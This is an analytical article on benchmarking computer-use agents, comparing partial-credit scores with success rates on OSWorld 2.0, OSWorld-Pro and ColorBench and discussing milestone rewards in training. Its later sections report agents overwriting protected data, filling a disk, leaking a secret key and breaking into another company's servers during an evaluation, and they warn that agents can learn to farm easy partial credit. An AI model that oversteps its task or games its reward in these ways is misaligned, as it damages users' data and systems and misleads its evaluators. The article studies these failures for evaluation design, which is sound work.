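GraceBench uses its graphs only to judge runs on a real phone, while *ColorBench* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph in place of the phone. The agent sees a stored screenshot and chooses an action, and the program follows the matching arrow to another screenshot. The agent can go back after a mistake or take a different route, but it can't spend money or message a real person.

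The benchmark has 175 tasks in 21 apps, and the shortest correct paths average more than 13 steps. To collect screens, Song and colleagues had models explore four apps broadly, which produced 6,300 screenshots, and had people carry out long tasks, which produced another 1,343. They also added wrong turns that models had taken when attempting the tasks. After merging and cleaning, 1,989 screenshots remained.

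ColorBench gives two nearly identical pages separate nodes if an action changed the state between them, as when the user adds an item to the cart. It merges pages that differ only in recommended content into one node, and the program shows one of them at random.

Each task has milestones along its routes. The completion rate is the share of milestones a run reaches, and the run succeeds if it reaches all of them. GLM-4.5V reached 51.5% of the milestones on average and completed 28.6% of the tasks, while the larger Qwen3-VL-235B reached fewer milestones (46.1%) but completed slightly more tasks (30.9%).

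A fixed graph is useful only if it contains the screens that agents try to reach. Song and colleagues found that the models tried an average of 1.9 different actions per screen, not counting general ones such as going back. They take this as evidence that a limited graph is enough, but the runs took place on the graph itself, so the result can't show what agents would have done on screens it lacks.

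Song and colleagues also compared failures on the graph with failures on real phones. In about half of their ten published examples, the agent failed in essentially the same way in both settings. In one of the others, the agent tapped an advertisement on the phone but failed to search for food on the graph. Since all ten examples are failures, they don't show whether an agent that succeeds on a phone would also succeed on the graph.

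### When apps change

All of these methods depend on apps that companies keep updating. Chai and colleagues caution that A3's tasks and checking programs are written for specific app versions, so results may differ on other versions. The earlier edition of A3 had 201 tasks. The current one, published under the same title (Chai, Tang and colleagues, 2026), has 100 tasks in 20 online apps.

*MAGNET* (2026), a memory system for agents, distinguishes two kinds of change. In appearance drift, a button looks different but does the same thing, as when Twitter's icon became an X. In workflow drift, the steps change, for example when a currency setting moves to another menu. On a screen-transition graph, appearance drift makes nodes harder to recognize, while workflow drift leaves arrows wrong or missing.

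Parts of an old route may still work. *Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors* (2026) simulates routes that begin correctly but end with outdated steps. An agent scored against such a route would appear to start well and then get lost, even if every step it took was correct in the new version of the app.

These errors can be hard to notice. *REBASE* (2026) studied agents that reuse recorded paths and found, on new versions of nine apps, that outdated paths fail silently. An outdated scoring graph could also fail silently, because the program would still return a completion rate and a deviation rate. If an agent's score drops from one test to the next, researchers should check whether the app changed before concluding that the agent got worse.

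*DeltaReplay* (2026), another method for reusing an agent's past work, notes that app graphs need repair or fresh exploration after major interface updates. Smaller repairs may be manageable. *WebCanvas* (2024), a benchmark that checks intermediate steps on live websites, reports fixing 18 items in three months, with about half as much human work per task as the original annotation. GraceBench could reduce the work further by replaying each task's reference path before a new round of tests and repairing the graph only where the replay fails, though this wouldn't reveal new routes.

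ColorBench's screenshots never change, so it doesn't suddenly break and its scores remain comparable over time. But as the real apps change, the scores gradually come to measure performance on an old version. An agent that has learned a newer layout might even do worse on ColorBench than on a real phone.

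## What partial scores add to success rates, and what they cost

A benchmark that lists sub-goals can report a success rate and a partial score from the same runs. The two numbers can lead to different conclusions about which agent is better, what developers should fix and what they should reward in training. OSWorld 2.0 and OSWorld-Pro publish both numbers, so readers can check what the partial score adds.

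### Two scores for the same runs

Each of the 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* has about 27 weighted checkpoints. The partial score is the average share of a task's credit that an agent earns, and a task counts as finished only if the agent earns all its credit. The average credit on unfinished tasks is therefore (partial score − success rate) / (100 − success rate).

| Agent | Success rate | Partial score | Average credit on unfinished tasks |
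|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.33% | 77.67% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.34% | 62.72% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | 19% |

The first two rows come from a copy of the leaderboard on the *OSWorld 2.0* page of Snorkel AI, a partner in the project. The other rows are XLANG Lab's results from June 2026.

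Partial scores help most in comparing the models at the bottom of this table. Sonnet 4.6 finished nine tasks and MiniMax M3 finished five, a difference that could easily be chance. But Sonnet earned almost twice as much credit, which is much better evidence that it is the stronger agent. On the longest tasks, which take people more than 163 minutes, none of the models that XLANG Lab plotted finished anything, so the success rate couldn't rank them.

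This advantage shrinks once agents start finishing tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 have nearly the same partial score, although Opus finished about six more tasks. XLANG Lab concludes that Opus is mainly better at turning partial progress into finished tasks. A difference of six tasks out of 108 is weak evidence, but Opus 4.8's larger lead supports the same conclusion. The success rate is more useful to a user choosing between these agents.

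Two models with similar average scores can also fail in different ways. GPT-5.5 earned no credit on 19% of the tasks, and Opus 4.7 earned none on 31%. Their averages are almost equal, so Opus must have scored higher on average on the tasks where it earned any credit.

Partial scores for each type of task give a first idea of where an agent is weak. GPT-5.5 scored 51.2% on tasks that require visual precision, compared with 43.9% for Opus 4.7. Opus led by 52.0% to 43.1% on tasks where the agent should stop and ask the user something, though there are only six of these. The scores suggest which traces to read, but someone still has to read them to find out what went wrong, because an agent with a low score may have failed before it reached the difficult part. XLANG Lab therefore also labeled runs by whether the agent handled the difficulty, failed because of it or never faced it.

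### What extra effort buys

XLANG Lab also argues that letting a model compute for longer mostly increases partial credit rather than the number of finished tasks, but its main comparison doesn't support this very well. Opus 4.8 produced about six times as many tokens per task as GPT-5.5. Its partial score was 5.3 percentage points higher, and its success rate was 7.6 points higher, a much bigger improvement in relative terms.

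Comparisons within one model are more convincing. When Sonnet 4.6 went from medium to maximum effort, its partial score rose from 33.9% to 41.5%, while the number of finished tasks fell from ten to nine. Opus 5 had a similar result on Snorkel AI's list, where raising its effort from "high" to "xhigh" increased the partial score from 68.9% to 73.1% but lowered the success rate from 36.9% to 33.3%. At maximum effort, both scores were higher again. Because the differences are only a few tasks, it's hard to conclude more than that the two scores don't always rise together.

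### Which tasks the score covers

Snorkel AI's list has a second entry for Opus 5 at maximum effort, with a success rate of 31.43% and a partial score of 68.31%. The success rates differ by 13 percentage points for what appears to be the same agent. A change in the benchmark may partly explain the difference. XLANG Lab warns that fixes to tasks, websites and code can affect scores, so people should compare results only within one release.

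The number of tasks may also differ. A single run over 108 tasks can't produce a success rate of 44.33%, because finishing 47 tasks gives 43.52% and finishing 48 gives 44.44%. Finishing 43 of 97 tasks does give 44.33%, so the entry probably leaves some tasks out. If the other 11 had no valid result, counting them as zero in both scores would lower the success rate to 39.8% and the partial score to 69.8%. *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that explore unfamiliar software on their own, covers the 82 tasks that run offline and applies this stricter rule to one task whose setup failed.

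More recent entries have similar complications. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2* leaderboard, which collects published results, lists Claude Fable 5.1 with a partial score of 77.9% and a success rate of 41.7%, but Anthropic modified some tasks and the grading for that run. GPT-6 Astra's partial score of 72.6% covers only the offline tasks. Simular Sai has almost the same partial score, 73.0%, with a success rate of 28.25%. In these results, recent agents earn most of the available credit, but the scores are a poor basis for ranking them.

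### Failures cluster within tasks

OSWorld-Pro shows more clearly how two agents can swap places. Wang and colleagues tested 14 models on its 305 tasks. Their headline figure is still a success rate, the share of tasks in which the agent completed every feasible sub-goal. They also report the share of feasible sub-goals completed. These are the results for seven of the models:

| Model | Sub-goals completed | Tasks completed | Tasks expected if failures were independent |
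|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.2% | 74.4% | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.1% | 74.8% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.0% | 76.7% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.7% | 77.7% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 75.7% | 24% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 78.2% | 55.1% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.9% | 59.0% | 3% |

Luna completed more of the sub-goals than Opus 4.8 but fewer of the tasks, a reversal like the one in CRAB. The ranking of Qwen and Gemini also reverses between the two measures. Opus 4.8 finished only about ten more tasks than Luna, so that difference may be chance. The difference in sub-goals is probably real, because all three GPT-5.6 models completed about 93% and none of the four Claude models completed more than 91%.

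The last column is a calculation. A task has 9.2 sub-goals on average. If Luna had a 93.2% chance of completing each one, regardless of what happened to the others, it would complete all of them with probability

0.932^9.2 ≈ 0.52.

For Opus 4.8 the same calculation gives 0.867^9.2 ≈ 0.27. Tasks are somewhat shorter without infeasible sub-goals, but even with eight sub-goals the predicted success rates would be only 57% and 32%. The actual rates are far higher, so the missed sub-goals must be concentrated in relatively few tasks.

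This is what one would expect when each sub-goal depends on the ones before it. Consider a task with nine sub-goals in which an agent completes each with probability q and achieves nothing more after its first failure. Its success rate is q⁹, and the average share of sub-goals completed is

(q + q² + … + q⁹) / 9.

To match Opus 4.8's success rate, q has to be about 97.2%. The formula then gives a sub-goal completion rate of 87.1%, close to the 86.7% that Wang and colleagues report. Opus 4.8's results therefore look like those of an agent that usually succeeds but, when it gets stuck, completes none of the remaining sub-goals.

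The same formula predicts 85.2% for Luna, well below its actual 93.2%. Luna's unfinished tasks are much closer to complete than Opus 4.8's. If these tasks have the average 9.2 sub-goals, Luna missed about 2.4 in each, compared with about 5.5 for Opus 4.8. Luna may tend to fail late, or the judge may have overlooked isolated sub-goals that Luna completed.

These near misses could matter to a user willing to finish the work. The two agents finish about the same number of tasks, but Luna leaves less to do when it fails. It also costs $0.51 per task, compared with $5.60 for Opus 4.8. A user who can't take over, or who can't tell which sub-goals are missing, benefits less from Luna's higher partial score.

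Requiring every sub-goal also makes the success rate sensitive to mistakes by the judge, which assessed 94.1% of sub-goals correctly. Suppose half of its errors are failures to credit completed sub-goals, and these are spread at random. A perfect run would then get credit for 97% of its sub-goals on average but pass as a whole only about 76% of the time. The seven best models all scored between 70.8% and 77.7%, so the judge's errors could be lowering their scores. The errors probably cluster, though, which would make the effect smaller.

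### Which actions fail

The step labels in OSWorld-Pro can locate weaknesses that neither overall score reveals. From Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, the success rate rose by only one point and the share of completed sub-goals fell, but the share of dragging and mouse-moving actions that made progress rose from 41.0% to 74.3%. For MiniMax M3, only 39.0% of clicks made progress, and Wang and colleagues found that it often missed the button it was trying to click. A developer can act on that finding much more easily than on the model's 28.9% success rate.

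The labels also show wasted effort in successful runs. In one task, Opus 5 completed every sub-goal but at one point spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to the goal. When a sub-goal was impossible, Opus 5 gave up after 9.5 steps on average, while Claude Sonnet 5 continued for 39.8.

These findings come from labeling individual steps, which takes more work than counting completed sub-goals but revealed the missed clicks that a completion ratio alone would not have shown. They also depend on the judge's ratings of progress, which match human judgments less often than its ratings of completion do.

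### The case for counting only finished tasks

Someone who asks an agent to file an expense claim wants the claim filed. A partly completed claim helps them only if it saves them time, which depends on how easily they can see what the agent has done.

Suppose a task takes 96 minutes by hand, roughly the median in OSWorld 2.0, and checking the agent's work takes 30 minutes whether or not it finished. A finished task saves the user 66 minutes. If the agent did half the work, the user still has 48 minutes left to do after checking it, so the saving is only 18 minutes. The partial score is 50%, but the user saves only 27% as much time as with a finished task. If checking takes more than 48 minutes, checking and completing the half-finished task takes longer than doing the whole task by hand.

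But by the same reasoning, zero can be the wrong score. Under these assumptions, an agent that does 90% of the work saves the user about 56 minutes, so scoring it the same as an agent that did nothing would be as misleading as calling the task finished.

All of a task's value can also depend on the last step. An expense claim that the agent fills in perfectly but never submits pays nothing. Designers can give submission more weight or make it a condition for any credit, but the right choice depends on who takes over from the agent. A person can submit a correct claim in seconds, so the agent's work may still be very useful to them. A claim submitted with wrong details may take much longer to fix. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, agents submitted an expense claim with wrong fields and incomplete supporting documents.

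A more serious objection is that unfinished work can leave the user worse off than no work. In a purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 overwrote a protected row of a spreadsheet instead of adding new rows. In another task, an agent saw that the computer had only about 398 MB free and downloaded 372 MB of audio files anyway, which filled the disk. A partial score that counts only desired steps credits the progress without deducting for the damage.

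Success-only scoring doesn't solve this problem. XLANG Lab describes an agent that uploaded a code repository but exposed a secret key stored in one of its files. If the success test checks only the upload, that run gets full marks. XLANG Lab runs eight separate checks for side effects, such as leaked credentials, damaged documents and changed security settings, and reports the results separately from both scores. This seems right, because even a lot of progress shouldn't cancel out a leaked password.

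Wang and colleagues also argue for examining the process. As agents become more capable, they can reach the right result by unacceptable means, as when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers during an evaluation. A trace can reveal this, but a list of completed sub-goals usually won't, because sub-goals specify what the agent should do and not what it should avoid.

The last argument for success-only scoring is that it doesn't require people to agree on how to divide a task. They may disagree about whether a search is one step or three, but still agree on whether the user got the right restaurant. Designers still have to make some choices, however. In OSWorld 2.0, success means passing every checkpoint, so people have to decide which conditions to check.

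Designers who report only a success rate don't have to decide how much each condition is worth. If a designer splits one condition into two that together require the same thing, the partial score can change, but the success rate stays the same. This makes the success rate the better main measure whenever agents finish enough tasks for it to distinguish them, with the partial score as a second measure.

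### Partial scores as a training reward

Developers can also use these scores to train agents. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. A common method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that scored above the group's average.

If only success earns a reward, comparing a group of attempts at the same task teaches the agent nothing when they all fail, because they all score the same. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of completing a task and makes eight attempts per group. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%, so the agent learns nothing from the other 85% of groups. With partial rewards, an attempt that completed five steps would still score higher than one that completed two.

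The danger is that the agent learns to collect easy steps. Take a task with six steps and two ways of approaching it:

| Approach | Average share of steps | Success rate | Share of steps plus 1 for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always completes the first four steps and stops | 0.67 | 0% | 0.67 |
| Completes everything 60% of the time and nothing otherwise | 0.60 | 60% | 1.20 |

An agent rewarded only for the share of steps it completes would learn the first approach, even though that approach never finishes the task. With an added bonus for finishing, it would learn the second instead. A designer who uses partial credit in training should therefore keep that bonus large.

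Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested a combined reward of this kind in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*. A language model reads a successful run, lists its milestones, such as "Search button clicked", and updates the list when the agent finds a better route. During training, a program compares the description of each action with the next milestone and counts that milestone as reached if the two are similar enough. The agent can't skip milestones.

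The reward for success stays in place throughout. In successful runs, the extra reward goes only to the actions that reached a milestone. In failed runs, each action also receives a base reward equal to the share of milestones the run reached. Zheng and colleagues compared this with rewarding only the outcome, and with a process reward that scores every step. These are the success rates for a model with seven billion parameters:

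| Reward | AndroidWorld | MobileMiniWob++ |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| Outcome only | 39.7% | 51.1% |
| Every step scored | 36.2% | 58.8% |
| Outcome plus fixed milestones written by people | 41.4% | 63.0% |
| Outcome plus adaptive milestones | 44.0% | 61.1% |

Both kinds of milestone did better than the outcome alone on both benchmarks. The fixed, human-written list, which is closest to a task graph, averaged 52.2%, almost the same as the adaptive list's 52.6%. So most of the benefit seems to come from having milestones at all.

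Some of the differences are small. AndroidWorld has 116 tasks, so the agent trained with adaptive milestones completed about five more tasks than the one trained with the outcome reward. Zheng and colleagues also stress the results on hard tasks, where the success rate was 19.0% with milestones, 9.5% with the outcome reward and 14.3% before training. Those percentages are consistent with four, two and three completed tasks out of 21, which is too few to show that milestones are especially helpful on long tasks.

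Their test of the separate parts is more informative. Removing the base reward from failed runs caused the largest drop in performance, while adding it to successful runs also made the agent worse. These results fit the argument for partial credit quite well, since partial credit helps distinguish failed runs from one another but mostly adds noise once the agent has completed the task.

There was also little sign of agents collecting easy credit on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. Agents there are graded on both a success rate and an average score that includes credit for partly suitable products. With one training algorithm, the milestone reward produced a higher success rate than the outcome reward (63.3% versus 57.0%) but almost the same average score (80.7% versus 80.5%). If the agent had only learned to gather partial credit, its average score should have risen while its success rate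 did not.

The adaptive method needs a successful run before it can write any milestones, so it can't help with tasks that the agent has never completed, which is where partial rewards are most needed. A graph drawn in advance would work for these tasks, provided that its steps lead to the goal.

*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent on presentation-editing tasks using different rewards from the same judge, then measured its success on new tasks. The success rate was 35.9% with a yes-or-no reward and 33.6% with a continuous score. Adding the average score of the individual steps to the continuous score raised its success rate to 38.8%. Success rates in repeated runs typically varied by about two percentage points, so the difference between the yes-or-no and continuous rewards may be noise, and the gain from adding step scores is only suggestive. The continuous score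 also includes things other than progress, such as how much of the route was redundant, so this isn't a direct test of rewarding sub-goals.

Rewards for individual steps need care, partly because an action can be correct but useless, such as opening a menu the task doesn't need. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) addresses this by grouping actions by the sub-goal the agent was pursuing. It scores both how well the agent carried out the actions and whether they contributed anything, then revises each group's score in light of the whole run.

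### Computing progress but rewarding success

Yoon, Park and colleagues (2026) used partial scores more cautiously in *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals*. They used software manuals to generate practice tasks and step-by-step plans, then had agents attempt the tasks. A language model judged each attempt as a success or failure and gave it a progress score from 0 to 1, which they used only to check the judge's consistency. Failed attempts received a reward of 0 regardless of progress, while successful ones received 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.1 for taking fewer steps than other attempts at the same task.

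They don't explain why they left progress out of the reward, but their setup suggests two good reasons. First, the judge received only the last five screenshots of runs that averaged about 33 steps, so much of the evidence for earlier progress was missing. Second, its verdicts on the simpler question of success matched OSWorld's official tests in only 91 of 114 runs. A fine-grained score based on the same evidence could easily have rewarded the wrong runs.

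Yoon and colleagues also had less need for partial credit. Their agents had plans to follow, so they succeeded in about 39% of attempts on average. With five attempts per task, about 92% of groups would contain at least one success if attempts were independent and equally difficult. When all the attempts in a group succeeded, the speed bonus could still give them different scores.

On spreadsheet tasks, giving an agent plans raised its success rate from 14.5% to 25.5%, and training it as well raised the rate to 34.0%. The training rewarded only success, and Yoon and colleagues didn't test the same training with a progress reward, so the results don't show that rewarding success alone was better. They do suggest that helping an agent succeed more often can be an alternative to rewarding progress in its failed attempts.

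### What to report with a partial score

Partial scores should be reported alongside success rates. According to Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0* table, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol with a partial score of 62.6% and no success rate. Snorkel AI lists the agent's success rate as 27.34%, but a reader who saw only the partial score could easily think it had finished most of its tasks. The research group Epoch AI takes a safer approach, charting the success rate and keeping the partial score in its downloadable data.

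An agent that gets halfway through every task can have about the same success rate and average partial score as one that nearly finishes half of them and fails completely at the rest. A report should therefore also give the distribution of partial scores, such as the share of runs that earned no credit and the share that earned at least 90%, so that readers can see near misses directly.

The task graphs and weights should be public so that readers can see what an agent did to earn its credit and test how much the results depend on the designer's choices. If another reasonable set of weights reverses the order of two agents, evaluators shouldn't claim that one made more progress.

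A report of scores that rely on a judge needs to include the judge's error rates on sub-goals in each main agent's runs, listing wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected steps separately. The two kinds of error can cancel out in a partial score, but a single wrongly rejected step is enough to turn a success into a failure.

A report should name the benchmark release, state how many tasks the scores cover and explain how it counts runs without a valid result. For Opus 5's higher score on OSWorld 2.0, counting those runs differently could by itself change the success rate by more than four percentage points.
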